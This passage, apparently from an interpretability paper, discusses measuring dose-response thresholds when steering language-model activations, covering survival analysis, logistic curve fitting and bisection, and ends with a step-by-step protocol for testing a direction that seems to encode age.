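The share of features that never reached the threshold ranged from zero in Llama-3.1-8B to 46% at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B. Leaving these features out can make two layers look more alike than they are. In Gemma-2-9B, the average threshold was 4.25 at layer 20 and 4.83 at layer 36, but those averages cover 97% of the features at layer 20 and only 54% at layer 36. It is safer to record the missing thresholds as "above 20" and compare the layers using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

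The estimates also depend on the cutoff. In one set of features, raising it from 5 to 20 percentage points increased the share that never reached it from 3% to 30%. They depend on the scoring method too, because the researchers' keyword search found only 57.5% of refusals. If it misses the same share at every dose, a measured increase of 10 points corresponds to a real increase of about 17, and the recorded thresholds are too high. At a coefficient of 20, the keyword search agreed with an independent judge only half the time, because much of the text was incoherent.

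Fitting a logistic curve uses all the doses instead of just the one where the response crosses a cutoff:

p = b + (t − b) / (1 + exp(−k(α − m)))

Here b is the starting level, t the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the steepness. The fit is unreliable if the sweep ends too early. The table compares two curves with b = 0 and k = 1.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100%, midpoint 4 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
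| Ceiling 50%, midpoint 3.3 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 21% | 33% |

A sweep that stops at dose 2 can hardly distinguish these curves, although one has twice the ceiling of the other. Steepness is hard to estimate when the whole change happens between two neighbouring doses, as in Jeong's experiment with anger in GPT-2. Any large enough k then fits equally well, so the data give only a lower limit on k.

Extra doses are most useful inside the interval where the response changes. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change narrows an interval between doses of 5 and 10 to a width of about 0.16 in five steps. This assumes the response crosses the cutoff only once, so a coarse sweep of the whole range should come first.

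### A protocol for one numeric direction

Suppose a direction seems to represent age, and the model writes every whole number up to 999 as a single token. The steps below start with the ones that disturb the model least.

1. Find the direction with one group of people and run all later steps on another. Wu and colleagues, who audited steering in 17 models, show why this matters. In one model, the neurons that best picked out a concept separated it from others by about six standard deviations on the examples used to choose them, but by only about two on new examples.

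2. Record the natural activations. Measure their length, how far they spread along the direction, and their cosine with it. Give each dose as a share of the activation's length, and mark on the axis where the natural range ends.

3. Sweep each prompt separately, with pushes both ways. Save the logits of all the numbers, the written answers and the activations at every later layer. Repeat the sweep with random directions of the same length and with a direction for another quantity, such as height. If height works as well as age, the direction probably makes numbers larger in general.

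4. Narrow down each jump by halving the interval around it. Keep the prompts whose answer never changes, and record the largest dose tested on them.

5. Plot the log-odds between the answers before and after each jump. If the line is straight, softmax and decoding are enough to explain the jump. If the model skipped some ages, follow a curve through the average activations for successive ages and see whether they return. There is then no reason to look for a threshold in a reader.

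6. If the log-odds are flat at small doses, find the layers where the flat stretch develops, and freeze their MLPs. If they level off at large doses, plot them against the angle and check whether unrelated prompts end up with the same distribution over next tokens.

7. Add evidence about age to the prompt, for instance that the person has just retired, and compare the doses that give equal log-odds with and without it. A constant gap suggests that the push reaches the reader uncompressed, and a growing gap suggests that the code saturates. Then partly ablate the neurons whose recorded outputs level off, and check whether the matching doses agree with the prediction.

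8. Test for range clamping only if a ceiling remains. Ask for the age of a person, a dog and a tortoise, and push along several directions that raise the answer. If the model clamps ages, the ceilings should be near 110, 20 and 190 years along every direction that is strong enough to reach them. If all three sweeps stop at the same number, a compressed code or a common numeral is a more likely cause.
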